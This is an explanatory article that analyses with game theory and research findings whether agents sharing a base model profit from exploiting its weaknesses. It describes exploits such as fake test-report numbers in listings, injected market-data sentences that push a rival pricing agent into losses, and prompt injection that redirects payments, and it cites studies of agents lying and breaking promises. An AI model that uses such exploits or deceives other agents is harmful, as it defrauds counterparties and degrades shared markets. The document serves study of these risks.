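# Does manipulating a shared reasoning procedure pay when the manipulators rely on it too?

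## What does it mean to manipulate a procedure you also rely on?

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model, now usually a large language model, to carry out a task for someone, such as buying parts or setting prices. Companies build many agents on a few models. Agents that share a model may also share its mistakes, so a trick that fools one of them may fool them all, including the agents of whoever plays the trick. Working out whether the trick is still worth playing takes both game theory and experiments.

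In an invented example, three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make industrial pumps and trade parts with one another. Each has a buying agent and a selling agent, and all six agents run on the same language model. Alder's selling agent discovers that the model rates a part as more durable whenever the listing cites a numbered test report, whether or not the report exists. Alder adds "40,000 hours, test report 7731-C" to the listing for its seals, and Birch's buying agent starts paying a premium for ordinary seals. But Alder buys its motors from Cedar, and Alder's own buying agent would overpay just as readily for a motor listed with a made-up report number.

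The language model in this story is the agents' base model, the trained model an agent runs on before anyone adds instructions and tools. Each running copy, with its own instructions and history, is an instance, so Alder's buyer and Birch's buyer are two instances of one base model. A base model is the most common kind of shared reasoning procedure, which is any model, inference method or rule of judgment that several agents use to decide, or that is used to judge them all. A weakness is a kind of input on which the procedure reliably errs, here the report number. The error must be reliable because nobody can plan on a random one. An exploit is an input or tactic that uses a weakness to benefit whoever supplies it. The manipulator, here Alder, is the agent that uses the exploit or the party that agent acts for.

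*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk it calls monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models all fail on the same input. In its hypothetical example, a fraud-detection system uses five agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues regard a common base model as the status quo inside organisations, since making agents different costs money. How much two agents' weaknesses overlap in practice has to be measured. Unlike Alder, the fraudsters don't rely on the model in their own affairs, so exploiting its weakness doesn't harm them.

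Alder can depend on the model in three ways, and a firm may depend on it in one way without the others. First, Alder reasons with the model when its buying agent works out what a motor is worth. Second, the model judges Alder if the three firms sell through an online marketplace that uses the same model to rank listings. A seller that uses no AI itself can still depend on that ranking for its sales. Third, Alder reads what the model produces if the model writes a monthly parts guide from those listings and Alder's engineers consult it.

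### How an exploit comes back

The most obvious danger is that someone else copies the trick. Cedar notices the report numbers and invents a few of its own, and Alder's buying agent overpays for motors. That can happen only if Alder reasons with the model. Cedar can also use fake reports to raise its own seals above Alder's in the marketplace ranking. This works as long as the model judges Alder, even if Alder's own agents run on something else.

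An exploit can also spoil an output that everyone uses. If half the listings cite imaginary reports, the ranking stops reflecting quality and customers, including Alder's, gradually leave the marketplace. The parts guide becomes unreliable in the same way. This can harm a manipulator that is judged by the procedure or reads its output, even if none of the manipulator's own agents has the weakness. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) models two content providers competing for a place in a search engine's answers. The model assumes that when both manipulations succeed, the conflicting signals reduce users' trust in the engine and the market shrinks. Some experimental evidence supports this assumption. In tests on plug-ins (add-on tools that a language model chooses among), *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*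 (2024) found that planted text could raise one plug-in's selection rate, but that plug-ins lost traffic overall when several of them attacked at once.

Prices are a common output too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which language models set each firm's price for 300 rounds. One firm could tamper with the market data that a rival's agent read, for instance by inserting the sentence "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." Demand in the simulation never changed, and the agents already had the formula for it. Yet in a two-firm market run on Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from Google, inserting that sentence turned an average profit of about 0.21 per firm per round into a loss of about 0.22 (converting the paper's profit index back into profits). The manipulator's own agent never read the sentence, but it responded to the victim's low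 price by cutting its own about 96% as far. Lee and Park report only profits averaged over both firms, but since the two prices fell by almost the same amount, the manipulator probably lost money as well.

Some manipulators take in their own planted content. For example, Alder's maintenance planner asks an agent how often to replace the seals on Alder's test rigs, and the agent consults the parts guide, which now contains Alder's false claim that the seals last 40,000 hours. This happens only if Alder uses the model to reason over material that contains the false claim, or reads something the model wrote from such material. A firm whose only connection to the model is its place in the ranking does not face this risk.

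In the fourth route, Alder's decision to manipulate is evidence that Birch will do the same, though it doesn't cause Birch to do so. Suppose Alder's selling agent decided to plant the line by running the base model on the facts of its market. Birch's selling agent runs the same model on much the same facts, so it may well reach the same decision. This route requires Alder to use the model to decide whether to manipulate. If a human manager had made the decision, it would be much weaker evidence of what Birch's agent will do, though the other three routes would stay open. Whether agents running the same model do choose alike is another empirical question.

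### Is "it would work on me too" a reason to stop?

A trick that also works on Alder's own buyer is not necessarily foolish for Alder to use, though a cautious manager there might argue that it is. Suppose Alder and Birch each earn $3,000 a week when neither manipulates, and the trick earns its user another $2,000 a week and costs its victim $3,000. Alder then faces four possible outcomes, depending on which firms use the trick.

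| Alder | Birch | Alder's payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| manipulates | refrains | T | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| refrains | refrains | R | 3 |
| manipulates | manipulates | Q | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 |
| refrains | manipulates | S | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The letters are the usual ones, except that most writers use P where Q appears here. Manipulating leaves Alder 2 better off whatever Birch does. If Birch refrains, Alder earns 5 by manipulating and 3 by refraining. If Birch manipulates, Alder earns 2 by manipulating and 0 by refraining. The difference of 2 is the gain from the manipulation itself. Alder's own vulnerability doesn't affect the comparison, because Alder loses 3 whenever Birch manipulates, whether or not Alder does too. If that loss were 30 instead of 3, manipulation by Birch would hurt Alder far more, but Alder would still be 2 better off manipulating as well (−25 instead of −27).

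A dominant strategy is one that does better than the alternative whatever the other side does. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could gain by changing its own move alone. Joint manipulation is the only one here, since a firm that stopped by itself would fall from 2 to 0. Yet both firms would earn 3 if both refrained. A game with this order of payoffs, T above R above Q above S, is a prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, though both would do better if both kept silent. According to the same entry, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Once Alder knows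 that the trick works on Birch's buyer, it doesn't need to predict what Birch will do.

The shared weakness does determine how bad the equilibrium is. Joint manipulation leaves the firms worse off than joint restraint exactly when the trick harms its victim more than it helps its user. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) describes the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, with a cooperator paying a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. If Alder shows restraint, c is the 2 it forgoes and b is the 3 it spares Birch. Because the benefit goes to Birch, it gives Alder no reason to hold back.

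Spoiling the shared output can change the game. Suppose one firm's fake reports do the marketplace no lasting harm, but two firms' fake reports together drive customers away, lowering each firm's payoff by a further 3. Q drops from 2 to −1, below the 0 that Alder gets by refraining while Birch manipulates. The order is now T above R above S above Q, which makes this a snowdrift game, named for two drivers blocked by a snowdrift who each want the other to shovel. Neither option dominates any longer. As Doebeli and Hauert explain, the best reply to a cooperator in this game is to defect, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Alder therefore gains from manipulating only if Birch refrains. The game has two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes, and in each, one firm manipulates while the other refrains.

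So the manager's worry matters when Alder's own actions cause the harm. If Alder's planners act on the false seal life and lose more than 2 as a result, manipulation leaves Alder worse off whatever Birch does. If Birch adopts the trick only because Alder showed how, Alder should count that loss too. That loss comes later, so a single-round table can't include it. Hu's model can, because the two providers meet repeatedly, each sees after every round whether the other attacked, and each can retaliate. If the two agents are bound to decide alike, only the R and Q rows remain possible, and joint restraint gives 3 rather than 2. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether Alder should count that in favour of restraint, given that its choice has no effect on Birch's.

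### Lying is a different thing from exploiting a flaw

Much of the experimental work on deception between language models studies agents that misstate their intentions, rather than agents that manipulate a procedure they also rely on. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They count a commitment as broken when the action departs from the announcement, and call the breach premeditated when the private plan already contained the departure. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), every agent runs on Gemma-3-12B, and some are instructed to mislead. The game reverses a tenth of all moves at random, and an agent lies if it breaks a promise to cooperate or passes off a deliberate defection as a random reversal. *Is Lying an Emergent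 Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) likewise treats deception as a gap between what an agent says it will do and what it does, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies public promises. The messages in such games are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and doesn't bind anyone.

A false promise can fool even a perfect reasoner, because the reasoner cannot see the other side's plan. An exploit can work even when the listener has every relevant fact. Lee and Park's pricing agents had the demand formula and still reacted to a gloomy sentence. That sentence made a statistically significant difference in all three models tested, while neutral sentences in the same place made none in any of nine comparisons. Another of their edits only rewrote a rival's price of 1.47 as "147 cents", which is true and promises nothing. Alder's report number falls between a lie and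 an exploit, since the claim is false but succeeds because the model gives weight to a reference it has not checked.

The difference affects which of the four routes an experiment can help us understand. Liars can suffer retaliation, and they can degrade a channel that everyone needs. Two instances of one model may also both decide to lie. But an agent that has just planned to break its promise is unlikely to believe that promise, whereas Alder's buyer, with no record of what Alder's selling agent made up, may well accept the 40,000 hours. We can therefore learn almost nothing from experiments on lying about manipulators that take in their own planted content. These experiments do cover agents that share a model, since Shi and colleagues observe that most strategic evaluations use groups in which every agent runs on the same one.

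Some experiments test real exploits, but they tend not to expose the manipulator to its own manipulation. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), sellers try loss-aversion appeals and prompt injection (planted text that imitates instructions) on buying agents, and with some models the injected text sends every payment to the manipulator. The experiment tests whether buyers can resist, and the sellers don't have to shop from the listings they doctored. Lee and Park likewise edit only the victim's data, so the manipulator's own agent never reads the sentence about weakening demand.

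## How far do agents on the same or related models share weaknesses?

The pump example assumed that a listing that fools Birch's buying agent would also fool Alder's. Computer security specialists made the same assumption about ordinary software in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an industry association. They warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and so were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The word is now used for AI too. A population of agents is a monoculture if its members use the same or closely related procedures and so tend to err together.

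### From identical software to shared rankings

Worms such as Nimda and Slammer attacked millions of Windows machines in the early 2000s. Geer and colleagues say the worms spread so fast because nearly all the machines had the same flaws. They also distinguish adding spare machines from adding different kinds of machines. Spares protect against random faults, because two machines rarely break down by chance at the same moment, but only a different kind of machine helps against an attack that can reach every machine. The five fraud-detection agents in Reid and colleagues' example are spares in this sense.

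Geer later made a rough estimate of the danger in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*. Suppose an infection that gets into a company spreads to every computer there. If the company has y users and each lets an infection in with probability x, the company escapes with probability (1 − x)^y. With 5,000 users, the probability of a company-wide infection passes one half once x reaches about 1 in 7,200. An exploit in a sales listing is less dangerous than a worm because it doesn't copy itself from one buyer to the next. It reaches only the agents that read the listing, until another seller imitates it.

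This argument assumes an attacker, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared procedure can hurt its users without one. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm either ranks the applicants itself or uses an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

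Suppose Alder and Birch each need an engineer and three people apply. One applicant is worth 1 to either firm, and the other two are worth practically nothing. Kleinberg and Raghavan study several models of how rankings go wrong. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order and φ, which is greater than 1, measures accuracy. Let each firm's own ranking have φ = 2, so that every further misplaced pair halves the probability, and let the shared ranking have φ = 2.2. The strong applicant then lands in each position with these chances:

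| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a firm's own (φ = 2) | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| shared (φ = 2.2) | 60.2% | 27.4% | 12.4% |

If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire the top two names on it. They miss the strong applicant only when that person comes third, so one of them succeeds 87.6% of the time, an average of 43.8% for each firm. If each firm uses its own ranking, the first to hire picks the strong applicant 57.1% of the time. When it picks wrongly, the second firm finds the strong applicant 73% of the time. Together they succeed 88.4% of the time, or 44.2% each. The shared ranking is more likely to put the strong applicant first, but when it doesn't, it puts them second only 69% of the time.

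Alder would still adopt it. These are Alder's chances of hiring the strong applicant:

| Alder uses | Birch uses | Alder's chance |
|---|---|---|
| shared ranking | own ranking | 46.3% |
| own ranking | own ranking | 44.2% |
| shared ranking | shared ranking | 43.8% |
| own ranking | shared ranking | 43.1% |

Alder and Birch each gain by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and end up at 43.8%, when they could have had 44.2% if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma that involves no deception.

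Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate two firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms will adopt to their joint loss. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on the same list. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

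The loss tends to be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's computed cases, with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. In another, the total loss is about 4%. The loss disappears once the shared ranking is good enough, and in the example above, both firms are better off using it when its φ is raised to 2.4. Later theoretical results are mostly similar. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option of sharing can do only modest harm if firms decide rationally whether to share. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), total welfare can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the shared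 ranking instead of just following it.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also describes a remedy in which the shared ranking averages many separate estimates. As the number of estimates grows, the firms become almost certain to hire the best people. But averaging removes only mistakes that differ from one estimate to the next. If a made-up test report inflates every estimate, it inflates the average too.

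### Wrong on the same questions

Models have correlated errors if they get the same questions wrong more often than chance would explain. For example, Alder's and Birch's buyers might both undervalue bronze bushings, though perhaps no seller can gain much from this. A shared exploit, by contrast, is a single input that makes many models fail, such as a sentence that makes both buyers overpay when added to any listing. Most of the measurements concern correlated errors, and they come from exam-style questions that nobody wrote to fool a model.

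The largest dataset comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Leaving out questions that either model got right keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

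When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and any reasonably good model would be more likely to choose them. Even so, some pairs agreed strikingly often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

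A firm that wants its model's errors to differ from those of other firms' models can't rely on buying from a different developer. On the Hugging Face questions, models agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more when they shared a developer and 7.6 points more when they shared an architecture. These effects are real but modest compared with how much unrelated models already agree. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

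In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, 20 models scored 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. The researchers simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job. The researchers also used the data to test the hiring theory. Among markets in which firms used language models, the applicants humans rated best had the lowest chance of a job when every firm used the same model. Firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models make more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but they are also more accurate, and here accuracy mattered more.

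Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a finer measure. Kim and colleagues looked only at the answer each model picked, whereas this measure uses the probability a model gives to every possible answer. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If two models each put an average of 0.7 on the right answer to four-option questions, by chance they agree on the right answer with probability 0.49 and on one of the three wrong answers with probability 0.03, for a total of 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1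 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 0 would mean the models are no more similar than chance, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models had higher κ. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta's Llama family right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%). The preference remained after they controlled for accuracy. So a marketplace that ranks listings with a model other than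 Alder's may still favour the kinds of mistake that Alder's agents make.

Both studies used models released by early 2025, and models have changed a lot since then. Newer evidence suggests that the overlap persists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper systems called decision models at scoring work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even when each vendor's higher-tier product was used. Shared training could be the cause, but so could unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the reference, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Where the raters' own standard is doubtful, two judges that both depart from it don't necessarily share an exploitable flaw.

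### One input that breaks many models

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure shared exploits directly in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They define systemic adversarial robustness as the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low value means that a few inputs can break that share. If no set of inputs can, the value is 1 by definition. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is how often attacks on each model separately succeed, or a transfer rate, which is how many models a single input breaks. Neither measures how many different inputs it takes to break most of a group.

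In a pool of ten models where exactly one input breaks each model and no input breaks two, breaking 80% of the pool takes eight inputs, so the systemic robustness is 8/10 = 0.8. In a second pool of ten, input A breaks models 1 to 6, B breaks models 5 to 8, C breaks model 9 and D breaks model 10. A and B together break eight models, so the systemic robustness is 2/10 = 0.2. Breaking all ten models in this pool takes four inputs, which gives 0.4. Yet the attack success rate is 100% in both pools, because an attacker who chose the best input for each model separately would break every model.

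Alder takes a much bigger risk in the second pool. Suppose Birch's buyer runs on model 1, and Alder writes a listing that fools it. In the first pool, Alder's own buyer is safe from that listing if it runs on any of the other nine models. In the second pool, the listing is input A, which also fools five of those nine.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues began with small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 classifiers: the first varied only the random starting values, the second also varied the training data and training method, and the third varied the architecture as well. The third pool was substantially more robust than the other two under the tightest limit on how far an attacker could alter an image, and it kept an advantage under looser limits. Diversity may not be the whole reason, because the third pool's classifiers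 were also more accurate (99.2% on average, against 98.0% and 98.3%), and a pool of models that are individually hard to break will also score well on this measure.

The next experiment deals with that problem by following the same models over time. The researchers trained a single teacher model, used it to label 240,000 images of digits, and continued training the 20 diverse classifiers on those labels, a process called distillation. As this training continued, the number of distinct attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers did not noticeably change.

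The ten-model pools show how that combination can arise. Distillation probably moves the weak spots without adding to them. Before the shared training, two classifiers might each mistake a 4 for a 9, but after different small alterations. Both then learn the boundary between 4s and 9s from the same teacher. Each is about as easy to fool as before, but the alterations that fool them now overlap, which a developer testing only its own model would not notice.

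The pattern is similar but less clean in language models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first trained a pool of ten small models on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier classified the model's answer to a harmful request as harmful. The pool's systemic robustness, again at 85%, fell by 15.0%, while the average robustness of the individual models fell by 5.3%. The pool-level decline appeared after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, and the individual decline became significant after about three twentieths.

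They then put two pools of larger models through two rounds of distillation, first on DeepSeek-R1 and then on reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table shows the average number of distinct attacks needed to break every model in a pool.

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

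Nearly all of the decline in the six-model pool came with the second teacher, while most of the decline in the eight-model pool came with the first, so neither teacher consistently had the larger effect. Some of the decline may be ordinary loss of robustness, since the small models also became easier to break individually. The counts are estimates because finding the true minimum is too hard in general, and they may be too high because the search can miss an input that breaks several models at once.

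The eight-model pool matters most for firms like Alder and Birch, because its models came from five developers and a customer would think of them as different products. Training on a common teacher still made them easier to break with the same attack. Two firms could therefore buy from different companies and end up with the same weakness because both models learned from a third. But getting a model to answer a harmful request differs from getting it to overpay for a seal, and the experiment doesn't show whether weaknesses of the second kind spread in the same way.

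### Can two instances of one model differ?

Two instances of one base model have the same trained parameters, so they should respond alike if they are given the same instructions, history and input and there is no randomness in the output. Any difference in what fools them has to come from their instructions, tools or memory, or from chance in how the model picks its words.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier reconsidered the 2003 report he had co-written. He pointed out that the Storm worm hit between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. If agents are like those computers, they could all share a flaw in their base model that can be used against only a few of them.

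How far agents share a weakness depends on where the flaw lies. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to give all its desktop computers the same software. The participants distinguished configuration attacks, which use mistakes in how someone set up a machine, from technology attacks, which use flaws in the software itself. They expected a single, carefully built configuration to reduce configuration attacks but amplify technology attacks. In an AI agent, the instructions and tools correspond roughly to the configuration, and the base model to the software. The report-number trick is a technology attack because the error is in the model. Careful instructions might block it, but an agent without them would still have the error.

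Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to change, but indirect evidence suggests that rewording them may leave much of its behaviour the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes a decision model whose maker warns that it may read negation and the scope of a statement too literally. Language models explicitly instructed to pay attention to both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which changing the prompts and sampling settings did not fix the lack of variety in a single model's output, such as the code it wrote. That study measured variety, though, not how easily a model is tricked.

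Tools could make a bigger difference. If Birch's buyer can look up test reports in a laboratory's register, it will find that report 7731-C doesn't exist, and the trick will fail even though the base model is still as easy to fool. This is the closest parallel to Schneier's firewalls. Memory could work similarly, because a buyer with a record of seals that wore out early has more reason to doubt the next claim of 40,000 hours than a buyer starting afresh. A manipulator might use private fixes like these to protect only its own agents.

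Language models usually pick each next word by a random draw, called sampling. Sampling can make two agents with the same weakness act differently in a single case, but their average exposure stays the same. Suppose the made-up report number leads the base model to overpay on 80% of draws. If Alder's and Birch's buyers each read one such listing, and the draws are independent, both overpay with probability 0.64 and exactly one does with probability 0.32. Over a hundred such purchases, each overpays about 80 times. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues removed this randomness from their language models, so their results don't show how much it matters in practice.

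Together, the theory and the measurements make it likely that agents on the same or related models share weaknesses. If a trick works on Birch's buyer, Alder should expect it to work on an agent with the same base model and a similar set-up, and it may well work on a rival company's model too. This work doesn't show whether Alder would profit from the trick. The worm writers in Geer and colleagues' report and the attackers in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' experiments have no machine or model of their own at stake. Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms do have something to lose, but they only choose a ranking and never tamper with one. To find out whether manipulation profits the manipulator, we need to return to games like the one between Alder and Birch, in which the same firm can both use an exploit and fall for one.

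## When does manipulation pay two rivals who depend on the same model?

The weekly profits in the pump example were arbitrary. Hu derives T, R, Q and S from how often an exploit works, what it costs, and how much damage two exploits do together. In Hu's game, published in January 2025 and since revised, two sellers' sales depend on how one language model ranks them. The sellers need not use that model for their own reasoning.

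### Four payoffs from three numbers

Let the market be worth 1 per round. If neither seller manipulates, each gets half. An exploit costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller's exploit succeeds, that seller takes the entire market. If both exploits succeed, the market shrinks to β < 1 and the sellers split it. Hu bases this shrinkage on experiments in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*.

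A lone manipulator earns 1 with probability p and 1/2 otherwise, minus the cost c. Its victim keeps half the market only if the exploit fails. If both manipulate, Alder gets β/2 when both exploits succeed (probability p²), 1 when only its own succeeds (p(1 − p)), 0 when only Birch's succeeds (p(1 − p)), and 1/2 when both fail ((1 − p)²). Weighting these payoffs by their probabilities, adding them up and subtracting c gives Q. The last column uses p = 0.8, c = 0.1 and β = 0.4.

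| Alder | Birch | Alder's payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| manipulates | refrains | T = (1 + p)/2 − c | 0.8 |
| refrains | refrains | R = 1/2 | 0.5 |
| manipulates | manipulates | Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.208 |
| refrains | manipulates | S = (1 − p)/2 | 0.1 |

Manipulation is the dominant strategy, since a seller earns 0.8 rather than 0.5 by manipulating when its rival refrains, and 0.208 rather than 0.1 when its rival manipulates. But when both manipulate, each earns 0.292 less than if both had refrained, a loss of 58%. The exploit itself costs each seller 0.1, and the smaller market accounts for the other 0.192. Apart from these two losses, manipulation only moves sales from one seller to the other.

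Which game the sellers are in depends on the cost of manipulating, c. Manipulating gains Alder p/2 − c if Birch refrains, and (1 − β)p²/2 less than that if Birch manipulates. With p = 0.8 and β = 0.4, manipulation is dominant when c is below 0.208. Between 0.208 and 0.4, it pays only against a seller who refrains, which makes this a snowdrift game. Above 0.4, it never pays. To roughly estimate realistic costs, Hu divides attack budgets of $15, $50 and $450 by a seller's gross profit per period from the relevant searches. Profits of $1,000 to $100,000 give values of c from 0.00015 to 0.45. Of these budgets, only $450 would put c above 0.208, and only for a seller whose profit is below about $2,200.

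### Why a rival might hold back

Alder and Birch will probably compete for more than one round. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains how firms in that position can keep prices high without any agreement. A firm that undercuts the others gains at once but suffers retaliation later, so it holds back only if it cares enough about later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares. A dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, and a dollar in the round after that is worth δ² dollars now.

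Because Hu's sellers see each other's past moves, they can both refrain until one of them manipulates, and from then on both manipulate for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A seller who always refrains earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A seller who breaks the restraint earns T once and Q in every later round, or T + δQ/(1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²).

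In the example, the threshold for δ is 0.3/0.592, or about 0.51. Refraining is worth more than breaking the restraint when δ = 0.6 (1.25 compared with 1.11), but less when δ = 0.4 (0.83 compared with 0.94).

How easily δ meets the threshold of 0.51 depends on how long Birch takes to notice and respond, because that delay sets the length of a round. If δ reflected only the interest a firm could earn on its money, manipulation would pay only if the interest rate exceeded 97% per round. If Birch needs k months, Alder collects T for k months before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.51, where δ is now the monthly discount factor. With a delay of a year, δ must be at least 0.945. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same effect for firms that can change their prices only at intervals.

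The weakness may also disappear. Hu's game doesn't include this possibility, but suppose the model's developer has a 10% chance of removing the weakness each month. Birch can't retaliate with an exploit that no longer works, so Alder should multiply δ by 0.9. Even if Alder values next month's money as highly as this month's, Birch now has to respond within six months to deter Alder. Regular model updates therefore shorten the life of an exploit but also give sellers a reason to use it before it is removed.

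Permanent retaliation is also about as harsh as a response can be. Hu considers a milder one, tit-for-tat, in which Birch answers one round of manipulation with one of its own and then returns to restraint. The threshold rises to 1 − 2c/p, or 0.75 here. A seller with δ = 0.6, whom the grim trigger would deter, does best under tit-for-tat to alternate, manipulating in one round and accepting the punishment in the next. Alternating is worth 1.34, compared with 1.25 for refraining throughout. Restraint is also harder to sustain if c is a one-off cost. Once Alder has found the report-number trick, it can presumably add such numbers to new listings for almost nothing. In that case, the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.51 to 0.61.

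Sellers patient enough to meet the threshold may still manipulate, because it is also an equilibrium for both to manipulate in every round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of which ended after a random number of rounds. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it wasn't.

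Dal Bó and Fréchette also tested a stricter condition, under which a player must still prefer to cooperate, backed by a grim trigger, when the other player is equally likely to do the same or to defect every time. This condition also depends on S, the payoff of a player who cooperates with a defector. If g = (T − R)/(R − Q) and ℓ = (Q − S)/(R − Q), the stricter threshold is (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), which is 0.58 for Alder and Birch. In the pooled data, 56% cooperated when δ met this condition and 16% when it didn't. Many players still defected even when the condition was met.

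Those players were people, but there is some evidence that language models can also hold back in repeated games. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), sellers run by language models can sustain prices above the competitive level in a repeated market where standard learning algorithms usually compete such prices away. The result depended on how the agents were deployed and whom they faced. Sellers in that market were tempted to undercut a rival's price and could not tamper with a ranking, so the result supports only the general idea that these agents can forgo a quick gain.

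### How a weaker exploit can end restraint

Hu finds that manipulation can become more attractive as exploits become less reliable. In one example, c = 0.05, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.55, and the developer makes the model harder to fool, so that p drops from 1 to 0.5.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| gain from breaking restraint (T − R) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| loss in each later round (R − Q) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
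| threshold for δ | 0.50 | 0.57 |

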